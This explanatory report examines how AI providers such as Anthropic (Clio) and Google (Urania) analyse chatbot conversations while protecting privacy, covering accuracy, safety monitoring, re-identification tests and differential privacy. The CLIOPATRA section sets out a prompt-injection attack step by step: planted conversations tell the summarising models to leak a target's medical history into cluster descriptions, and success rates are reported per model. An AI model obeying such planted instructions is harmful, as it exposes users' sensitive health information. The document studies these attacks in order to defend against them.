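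Since a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio also sorts them into successively broader groups. Tamkin and colleagues demonstrate this on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One user wanted to reduce the load on graphics chips while training a language model. Another asked for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio placed both under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who looked only at that level would learn very little about either conversation.

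### How accurate it was in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the stages by hand. Reviewers read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged by safety software, and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out topics. The team also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that, on average, 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

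Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, then had Claude invent subtopics and generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to the category that fitted best. It placed 94 percent of the conversations correctly, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

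These are good results for sorting common topics, but the tests don't measure how well Clio finds something as rare as Case B, which makes up one conversation in a million. The 20 test categories each averaged nearly 1,000 conversations, about 5 percent of the set.

They also measured only topics. Anthropic later warned that the 2024 paper had not validated questions about the assistant's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so its accuracy figures should not be used to support answers to them. A provider would need to ask those questions about the librarian. Today's models probably write better summaries than the Claude 3 generation did, but a better summary of her request would still omit the advice she received.

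### What safety teams found with it

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that it drops the minimum cluster size and the final check for personal details so that staff can find accounts that break the rules and act against them. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, results from this version can be linked to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff may see them. Designated reviewers can also open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster, whereas employees using Clio for research see no conversations.

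The clearest successes involved coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. Another cluster came from accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Someone reading conversations one at a time would probably have missed both. Clustering suits this kind of abuse because automated accounts produce large numbers of similar requests. It may work less well in Case B, where people would each describe their illness in their own words.

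Staff also used Clio when they did not know what to expect. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and staff ran a large sample of conversations using that ability through Clio to look for unexpected risks. Before that year's US elections, they had Claude select conversations related to politics or voting, clustered them, and read the results. They followed up on some clusters with further runs and limited manual review. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policies prohibit.

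Clio has also helped find mistakes in classifiers. Claude scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score in each cluster with the share that existing classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs, programmers asking about security, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of conversations in one cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

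Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as the truth for this comparison. This was reasonable because Claude had ranked concern much as human reviewers did in the set of 200 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84. However, if Claude and the classifiers missed the same harm, the comparison would show no disagreement to investigate.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In a 2026 pilot, outside researchers wrote questions about how people use AI, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per study from April and May of that year (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford laboratory studied how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory studied how users feel during conversations, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, never the conversations, and were free to publish findings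 that embarrassed the company.

Stanford's results show how much this arrangement can reveal. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations using 17 facets, which produced 891 clusters. Each cluster came with its size, a description, and the spread of answers to every other facet. The researchers found that 49.7 percent of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. In conversations labelled "personal medical guidance", the AI worked with little or no human direction only 4.9 percent of the time. This low figure is not necessarily reassuring, because the librarian also directed her own conversation, and the data could not show whether the medical guidance was any good.

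Anthropic's staff reviewed the clusters before handing them over. The company's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the share of open-ended clusters that staff redacted or removed, and the share of conversations in those clusters.

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
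| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that showed how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe a broader removal, of conversations that did not comply with Anthropic's usage policies. Anyone estimating misuse from the published data would need to know which description is right. Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London try to identify users from the clusters.

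Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford figures because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. Claude's answers depend on how a question is worded, and errors of this kind are hard to catch because nobody can open the conversations behind a cluster to check whether its description is fair. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. Outside partners could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

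Shao and colleagues practised on WildChat instead, where they could read the text. For each facet, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56 percent of the time at first, and the team revised the instructions until they matched on every conversation. This is weak evidence that the questions would work elsewhere, since it is easy to tune a question to ten known examples. The team then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but mainly to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

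### Why clusters can exaggerate harm

If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even when there isn't one. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical facet about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still and therefore dislikes running. A similarly worded question about harm could make thousands of ordinary conversations look like failures.

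The instructions for writing titles can make this worse, because they tell the model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That helps a safety team that would rather see too much than too little, but an ordinary answer about the law can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations before clustering them. It strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

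Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons as well. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small to show, so one description can cover unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although roughly one in ten on Claude.ai covers several topics.

Sharma and colleagues avoided some of these problems because Claude could answer "none" before any clustering began. They then grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which produced 132 clusters averaging about 55 conversations each. Clustering the whole sample by topic would have scattered these conversations among discussions of relationships, health and work. However, someone has to define the harm before this approach can be used.

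Researchers can sometimes check a model's labels without reading the text. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. The provider has no such record for the librarian, because it cannot tell whether she stopped taking her tablets.

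### How OpenAI and Microsoft do it

OpenAI and Microsoft have published large studies that sort conversations into fixed categories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* states that the company's researchers did not read users' messages. The study sampled about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, explains that GPT-5 classified the messages by topic, intent and whether they related to work, among other things. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the researchers also used a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

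In a much larger Microsoft study, *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found that health was the main topic on mobile phones at every hour of the day. In a shorter article of the same name, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain that their system extracts only a summary of each conversation. Classifiers then assigned each summary a topic and an intent, which gave about 300 combinations, according to *Microsoft study shows people use AI very differently at different times*.

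Fixed categories are better than Clio's clusters for following a trend, because a category can keep the same definition from one month to the next, but they are worse at revealing anything new. If Case B were as common as on the invented service, a sample as large as Microsoft's would include about 38 conversations from it. Each combination contains 125,000 conversations on average, so those 38 would simply be counted as requests for health advice.

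### What would show up in the three cases

The table gives the number of conversations from each case that a random sample of the invented service's weekly traffic would contain on average.

| Conversations analysed | Case A: common known harm | Case B: rare unnamed harm | Case C: single dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 38 | 0.25 | Almost certainly none |
| 1 million | 150 | 1 | Almost certainly none |
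| 50 million | 7,500 | 50 | Probably none |
| The whole week | 150,000 | 1,000 | One or a few, from one user |

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of Stanford's, would have only about a 3 percent chance of including enough Case A conversations to form a cluster, even though Case A affects 150,000 people a week. A sample of a million would include 150 on average, which would be enough if they were all grouped together. But if differences in wording split them evenly among four clusters, each would have about 38 and all four would be hidden.

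Thirty-eight conversations about suicide might also go unnoticed in a larger cluster. Stanford's run sorted users' requests into 185 clusters, with an average of 1,350 conversations each. The 38 would make up less than 3 percent of a cluster that size, and its title might mention only emotional support.

To count a known harm such as suicidal planning, the provider can skip the clusters and ask Claude whether each conversation shows signs of it. But if Claude had the same error rate as the detector in the first section, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 conversations in a sample of a million, on top of the 150 real cases, and researchers who could not read the text could not tell them apart. Even if Claude made no errors, the count would vary by chance from week to week, so a rise of less than about 25% might not reflect a real change.

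Larger samples would reduce the chance variation, and they are not very expensive. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations in 2024. At that price, a week of the invented service's traffic would cost about $490,000. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially to protect privacy, and a minimum of 500 would hide Case A even in a sample of a million.

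Case B needs far more data. A sample of 50 million contains about 50 Case B conversations, which would just reach the minimum if all of them fell into the same cluster. That is unlikely, because they read like ordinary health advice. If only one in twenty fell into the same cluster, the provider would have to analyse the entire week's traffic to get a cluster of 50.

Even that might not be enough to isolate Case B. If Clio sorted the billion conversations into 10,000 clusters, each would average 100,000 conversations, and Case B would make up at most 1 percent of one cluster. Isolating it would take clusters of about 1,000 conversations each, and there would be a million of them, with more titles than any team could read.

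A more specific question would probably help more than a larger sample. An analyst could select conversations about stopping prescribed treatment and ask what the assistant advised. A summary might then read "The assistant reassured the user that stopping epilepsy medication was reasonable", and it would be grouped with similar summaries. A doctor who saw that cluster would be alarmed. But the analyst would first need a reason to ask about treatment rather than any of the thousands of other things that might be going wrong. To confirm the problem, someone would then have to read some of the conversations, which the research version does not allow.

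Case C can never appear in research results, because they require a minimum number of users and Case C involves only one. Removing the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, would not help much. Clio would group the question about opening hours with similar questions, the anger at a former employer with other complaints about work, and the violent scene with other fiction. Staff who already suspected this user could trace all three to the same account, but the clusters would give them no reason for suspicion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

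## Testing whether summaries expose individuals

Somebody might learn about the librarian from the description of her cluster without seeing her conversation. Clio has no mathematical guarantee against this, so the claim that its descriptions are anonymous depends on tests.

### What counts as a successful attack

The librarian's neighbour could learn a great deal from a description that means nothing to a stranger. Almost any system can pass a test if the attacker is weak enough, so a useful test has to specify who the attacker is, what they already know, whether they can add conversations of their own, and what they must learn for the attack to count as successful.

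Anthropic published a threat model in August 2026, along with the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. The threat model uses the "motivated intruder" from UK data-protection guidance: a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public resource to do it. The intruder has all the published clusters, knows how Clio works, and can use the most capable AI models. Anthropic assumes that the intruder has none of its data beyond what it publishes.

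The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to something they discussed with Claude, or by learning a sensitive fact about them, such as a serious illness. Exposing a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, also counts. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people than to do the same for a cluster about swimming.

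The threat model excludes some leaks. Suppose that in a cluster of 100 conversations, 70 percent are rated "low" for frustration and 29 percent "medium". Anyone can work out that the last conversation was "high", even if Clio hides that figure. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the disclosures above. That seems fair for frustration, but the same subtraction would be more dangerous if the categories were diagnoses and the attacker already knew who was in the cluster.

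### Anthropic's own tests

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score text from a sample of 5,000 conversations on Clio's five-point privacy scale. About 10 percent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first round of summaries, the share fell to about 1.5 percent. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

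This is good evidence that Clio removes most of the names and employers that people mention in passing, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If every cluster had at least 50 conversations, the sample could have produced no more than 100 clusters, and finding no failures in 100 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. At that rate, a run with thousands of clusters could include dozens of failures.

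The scores also depend on the accuracy of the model that gave them. Tamkin and colleagues tested the model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained private information, and it classified 98 percent correctly. But they had made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. A description that contains no name but still points to one person is harder to recognise, and nobody in these tests was trying to produce one.

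### When summaries quote users

Security researchers sometimes plant a made-up string, called a canary, in a dataset to see whether it appears in the output. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 one-message conversations on 24 topics. Each had a 60 percent chance of being planted with canaries, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had descriptions that exposed at least one.

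That was almost bound to happen with so many canaries and descriptions that quoted users directly. Mehta intended it as a stress test, and the result doesn't apply to Clio's paraphrased summaries. Even in this test, only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked, because each description quoted so little.

Mehta then hid clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and had software mask anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. The leaks fell to zero. All 32 remaining clusters still had canaries in their conversations, so the masking was probably the main reason for the drop. But the software had been set up to recognise the canaries, and it would not have masked a description that could identify someone, such as "a school librarian with epilepsy".

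The minimum size also had a drawback, since it removed 22 of the 54 clusters. Most users were still represented, because the removed clusters held only about 7 percent of the canaries and so probably a similar share of the conversations.

### Planting conversations to expose one person

*CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, tests a much stronger attacker. The attacker knows someone's age, sex and one symptom, wants to find out what disease they have, and can add conversations to the data. The researchers built a local copy of Clio instead of attacking Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 random WildChat conversations plus one invented medical conversation, and repeated this for 100 invented patients.

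The attack exploits the minimum cluster size. If Clio hides clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, it works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a conversation containing the details they know about the target, so that Clio will probably place it near the target's own.
2. They add hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries, a technique called prompt injection. These tell the models to include any medical history in the cluster's description.
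3. They submit 49 copies. On their own, these are too few for Clio to publish, but if the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50.
4. They look through the published descriptions for one that matches the target and read off the disease.

The published cluster then meets the minimum, but 49 of its 50 conversations belong to the attacker.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded when different families of models ran Clio. An attacker who saw no clusters and guessed from the age, sex and symptom was right 22 percent of the time.

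| Models running Clio | Planted chats joined the target's | Disease found by keyword search | Disease found with an AI model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |

Some of these successes are lucky guesses, because the attacker always gave an answer. The researchers also tried a cautious version that answered only when a matching description named a disease. With Claude, it answered for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. With Qwen, it answered for 65 and was right for all but one, which explains the "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract. The cautious version is probably worse for a victim, since the attacker knows when to believe the answer.

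Claude may have done best partly because Clio's instructions were written for it. The copy used Claude Haiku 3, a 2024 model, for the first summaries. Even before any attack, 49 percent of these summaries still included the disease and 53 percent still included the patient's sex. A newer model might remove more, though a summary that never mentioned illnesses would be useless to anyone studying medical advice.

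When the researchers applied Clio's final privacy check to 163 clusters from which the cautious attack had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. More than half got the top score of 5, on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names and that age and sex are common information. This is consistent with the earlier 98 percent accuracy, because that test used descriptions with explicit private details inserted. Anthropic's 2026 threat model lists learning that a particular person has a serious illness as a harm, and by that standard the check failed on all 163 clusters, though one could object that Clio never promised to hide a patient's age or disease.

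The attack gets much weaker as the dataset grows, because the target's conversation is more likely to be grouped with other people's. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack in *CLIOPATRA* gave an answer for 26 percent of patients when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8 percent when it had 10,000 and 2 percent when it had 100,000. All the answers were right, but the 2 percent was only two patients.

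An attacker who does not know the minimum cluster size can plant extra conversations, but these make the target's summary less likely to be used in describing the cluster. When 1,000 conversations were planted among 100,000, they were clustered with the target's 9 percent of the time. Clio describes a cluster from only 50 of its summaries, so even then the target's would be included about one time in twenty. Overall, the attack would succeed against fewer than one target in 200.

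The invented patients were also easy targets, because the researchers had instructed a model to mention each patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history. Real users often leave some of that out. The experiment shows that Clio's design can expose people, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to develop Urania, Google's rival to Clio. His work on a rival system is a reason to examine the set-up closely, but the results clearly show the leaks.

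The consultant Ted explains in *Research highlight* that privacy specialists have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against an attacker who can add records. He concedes that Clio may be safe enough in practice, since Anthropic analyses only a sample and was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic's original privacy analysis did not rely on either point, and the second is weaker now that the company has published the pilot's clusters.

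### The outside audit and the dispute over planting

Before publishing those clusters, Anthropic gave them and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive of the project.

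Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. The case still shows that distinctive wording can get through all of Clio's layers and the staff's manual review. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that, so far, outsiders can study the company's data without compromising users' privacy.

Unlike *CLIOPATRA*, the audit used clusters from real Claude conversations, and it provides decent evidence that a curious outsider would struggle to identify anyone in this particular release. But the auditors worked only from finished clusters, so they could not test what happens when someone plants conversations beforehand.

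Anthropic considers it possible for an attacker to plant conversations, but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

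A study of 250,000 conversations from the invented service would include one in every 4,000 from a week's traffic. An attacker would need to submit about 196,000 conversations in the right week to get 49 of them into the sample.

*CLIOPATRA* replies that outside access makes such attacks easier, because a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance, could know its design in advance. It also notes that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators wanted Claude's answers to train their own models and had no apparent interest in Clio, but at that rate 196,000 short conversations would take less than two hours.

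So planting on this scale is feasible for a large organisation, though such an organisation probably has easier ways to find out whether a librarian has epilepsy. Random sampling is a better defence, because the sample has only a one in 4,000 chance of including her conversation, however many the attacker plants. An attacker willing to expose anybody could target thousands of people at once, but *CLIOPATRA* does not test this or establish how the different sets of planted conversations would affect one another.

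Sampling protects people less as samples grow. This is a problem for oversight because finding Case B might require the whole week's traffic, which would certainly include the librarian's conversation.

Human review is the least tested of these defences. *CLIOPATRA* presents a disguised attack that makes the published description look like a harmless request for help with a research paper. With Claude and 1,000 conversations, the attack produced an answer for 25 percent of patients, almost as many as the undisguised version. Only about 15 percent of the resulting descriptions contained the patient's age, sex or symptoms. The paper predicts that human reviewers would miss the rest, but includes no test with reviewers.

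### What a larger minimum would hide

Anthropic considers raising the minimum cluster size the most effective response to the problem the auditors found. It also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and to run the auditors' linking method on future releases. A larger minimum could weaken oversight considerably, while the other two changes should have little effect on it.

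The table applies three possible minimums to the invented service. It assumes that each harmed user has one conversation and, generously, that Clio puts all of those conversations in the same cluster.

| Minimum users per cluster | Accounts an attacker must control | Harmed users needed if Clio analyses the whole week | Harmed users needed if it samples 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
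| 50 | 49 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 499 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 1 million |

Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would protect small groups from a reader who has only the published clusters. It would do less against planting, because someone with 3,500 fraudulent accounts can easily supply 499 of the 500. People harmed by the assistant, however, cannot add to their numbers to reach the minimum.

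With a minimum of 50 users per cluster and the whole week's traffic, Case B could form a visible cluster if a tenth of its 500 users were grouped together. With a minimum of 500, all of them would have to be grouped together. With a minimum of 1,000, Case B could never form its own cluster, however much data the provider analysed or however good the summaries were.

A provider could apply the large minimum cluster size only to what it publishes and let a few authorised staff see smaller clusters. That is probably the best compromise, and Anthropic's safety teams already work without a minimum. But outside researchers would then have to rely on the company's account of rare harms. An epilepsy charity could commission a study of medical advice, find nothing alarming, and be unable to tell whether the assistant was safe or the affected group was too small to appear.

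## Publishing statistics with differential privacy

*CLIOPATRA* showed that a minimum cluster size fails when an attacker can fill the cluster with their own conversations. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result, even if the attacker wrote all the other conversations. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts before publishing them.

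### The definition

Imagine two copies of the provider's data that are identical except that only one includes the librarian's conversation. A program analyses one copy and publishes a result. If the program is differentially private, every possible result is almost as likely with her conversation as without it, so nobody can tell with confidence which copy it used.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard formula. A program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

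Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and the results would be useless. One record can make a result up to 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 148 times at ε = 5. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability, often around one in a million, that allows for rare exceptions.

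Survey researchers were using a form of differential privacy in 1965, long before it was formally defined. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes their method, randomised response. In the usual version, someone facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and let the second flip choose the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75 percent of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The interviewer can't be sure of any one person's true answer but can estimate the overall rate well from thousands of responses.

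### A noisy count

Suppose the provider counts the users whom the assistant encouraged to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the true count is 500, including the librarian. The program adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. At ε = 1, that number is zero 46 percent of the time, and each step away from zero makes a number 2.7 times less likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is about 1.4.

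| Published count | Probability with the librarian (true count 500) | Probability without her (true count 499) |
|---|---|---|
| 498 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 499 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 501 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 502 | 6.3% | 2.3% |

In every row, one probability is 2.7 times the other. If her neighbour thought there was a 50 percent chance that the count included her, seeing "500" would raise that to 73 percent, and no published number could raise it further. This limit would hold even if the neighbour had planted the other 499 conversations. For a doctor who wants to know how many people the assistant is harming, 499 or 501 is as useful as 500.

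### One conversation or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, which can be a conversation or everything one person wrote. Liu and colleagues treat each conversation as a record. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses the same formula but treats each person's data as a record.

This matters most for people who confide in an assistant often. If the librarian discussed her epilepsy in 20 conversations, a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation would mean that each one could make a published result at most 2.7 times as likely. These factors multiply, so all 20 together could make a result up to 485 million times as likely. The fact that she has epilepsy might therefore be exposed even though the guarantee protects each conversation individually.

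A per-user guarantee covers all of a user's conversations together, so the provider must cap how much each user can add to the count. It can count each user once, or count up to two conversations per user and double the noise to about 2.8.

Privacy also weakens as the provider publishes more. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) explains that, in the worst case, the ε and δ of successive publications add up. A weekly count with ε = 1 for each user would reach ε = 52 in a year. When each publication has a small ε, accepting a slightly larger δ gives a lower total ε. A daily count with ε = 0.1 adds up to 36.5 over a year, but an earlier formula quoted in the paper lowers this to about 14 if δ can grow by one in a million, and the paper's own result lowers it further. Either way, the provider has to set a maximum total in advance, known as a privacy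 budget, and stop publishing when it is used up.

Minimum group sizes have no such accounting. Cyffers notes that a reader can identify someone by combining two tables published from the same data, even if each table has a safe minimum group size. Differentially private results also stay private whatever anyone does with them later, which is called the post-processing property. For example, a language model can rewrite a noisy count as a paragraph without weakening the guarantee.

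However, the guarantee covers only the program's output. An employee who can open the librarian's conversation, or a court that obtains it, learns as much as they would without the guarantee. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not address the risks of collecting conversations.

### How Urania describes conversations

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence. Google's Urania gets round this by never letting the model that writes the descriptions see the conversations. It works in stages:

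1. The program builds a list of about 200 keywords. In one version, a language model suggests three to five for each conversation, a noisy selection step keeps those that many conversations share, and a model trims the list.
2. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
3. A differentially private form of k-means finds the cluster centres. Ordinary k-means would not do, because, as *CLIOPATRA* explains, a single unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself. The program then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.
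4. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster that then falls below a threshold.
5. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five relevant keywords from the list. The program counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most common.
6. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

An attacker can still plant a conversation that tells the model to reveal medical histories, but the model that writes the description never reads that conversation. The attacker can at most influence which keywords rank highest. Knop and Liu stress in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (2025) that the protection no longer depends on how well a model removes personal details.

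The librarian's cluster might get the keywords "medication", "health" and "side effects". "Epilepsy" could appear only if it were among the 200 keywords, and "reassured the user about stopping treatment" could not appear because it is not a keyword.

### What the noise removed

Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified copy without noise and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the copy's descriptions as correct and measured how many of its topics Urania recovered. The total ε below is the sum of the amounts for clustering and keyword counts, plus 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

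| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| "Very low" privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| "Low" privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| "Medium" privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| "High" privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the private clustering, which found fewer usable centres as the noise grew and placed some centres where there were no conversations.

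Between the two weakest settings, the number of descriptions fell by only 11 percent, but topic coverage fell by 36 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering was dropping certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. This is worrying for anyone looking for rare harms, since uncommon subjects are the most likely to be dropped. A larger dataset would help, because each conversation affects the results less among a billion than among a million, but they did not test anything near a billion.

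Even the setting called "high" allows one conversation to make a result 148 times as likely, which seems weak. Cyffers would object to judging it by ε alone. If someone uses randomised response to report which of 3,790 emoji they chose, telling the truth three-quarters of the time requires an ε of about 9.3, compared with 1.1 for a yes-or-no question. The same ε can therefore mean different things in different tasks, and the actual risk is often much lower than the worst case. The objection is fair, but a formal guarantee is appealing because it spares the provider from guessing how clever an attacker is, and a guarantee with a total ε of 17 is too weak to do that.

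The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Knop and Liu report that AI graders preferred Urania's descriptions up to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because they were more concise. But both systems' descriptions scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 when a model rated each system separately from 1 to 5.

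Liu and colleagues also tried a simple attack. They made sets of 100 conversations, half of which included one sensitive medical conversation, and tested whether the published descriptions revealed its presence. The attack scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu take this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with only 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance, and the test used ε = 21, at which the guarantee gives almost no protection. Urania's proof is a better argument for it when ε is small, but Urania recovered few topics at those settings.

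Google has kept working on Urania. A June 2026 conference talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026), covered its results, limitations and operational challenges.

### Counting inside sealed hardware

Google already uses a simpler system, which it calls provably private insights, in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. The system publishes only noisy counts, not free-text descriptions. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues describe how it works in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025).

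The phone sends an encrypted transcript to sealed hardware, where a small Gemma model answers a question about it, such as what kind of recording it is. The model handles one upload at a time, and the system resets it before the next. Another program adds up the answers, adds noise to the totals, and releases them. The system uses only transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

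Analysts can change the question freely because the privacy guarantee depends on how the program counts the answers. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that user. An analyst could try to cut the noise from 1.4 to 0.14 by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers. To prevent this, the service that holds the decryption keys records how often each upload has contributed to a result and stops releasing results from an upload once that upload reaches its limit.

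The noise has to be large enough to cover the most that one upload can add, so the system needs a cap on how many categories an upload can count towards. Choosing that cap from the data can leak information. Cheu and colleagues imagine a system that sets it at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per recording. An attacker submits 82 recordings that fit one category and 17 that fit two, and Alice's recording is the hundredth. When the recordings are sorted by number of categories, hers is the 83rd, so the cap equals her number and reveals whether her recording also fits a second, embarrassing category. Google therefore also adds noise when it estimates the cap, and uses a separate random part of the data for the estimate.

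Some labels are not known in advance, and a rare label could identify someone just by appearing. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) uses "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter" to illustrate the decision to release or withhold a label. Google uses ε = 1 per user when discovering labels.

Cheu and colleagues describe the protection more narrowly. Their system protects each upload separately, so it gives a per-user guarantee only if uploads are scheduled so that each user sends only one in the period. They planned to add a way to combine a user's uploads on the server. The two accounts are compatible if Recorder follows such a schedule, but a service whose users start ten conversations a week could not claim the same guarantee just by copying Recorder's settings.

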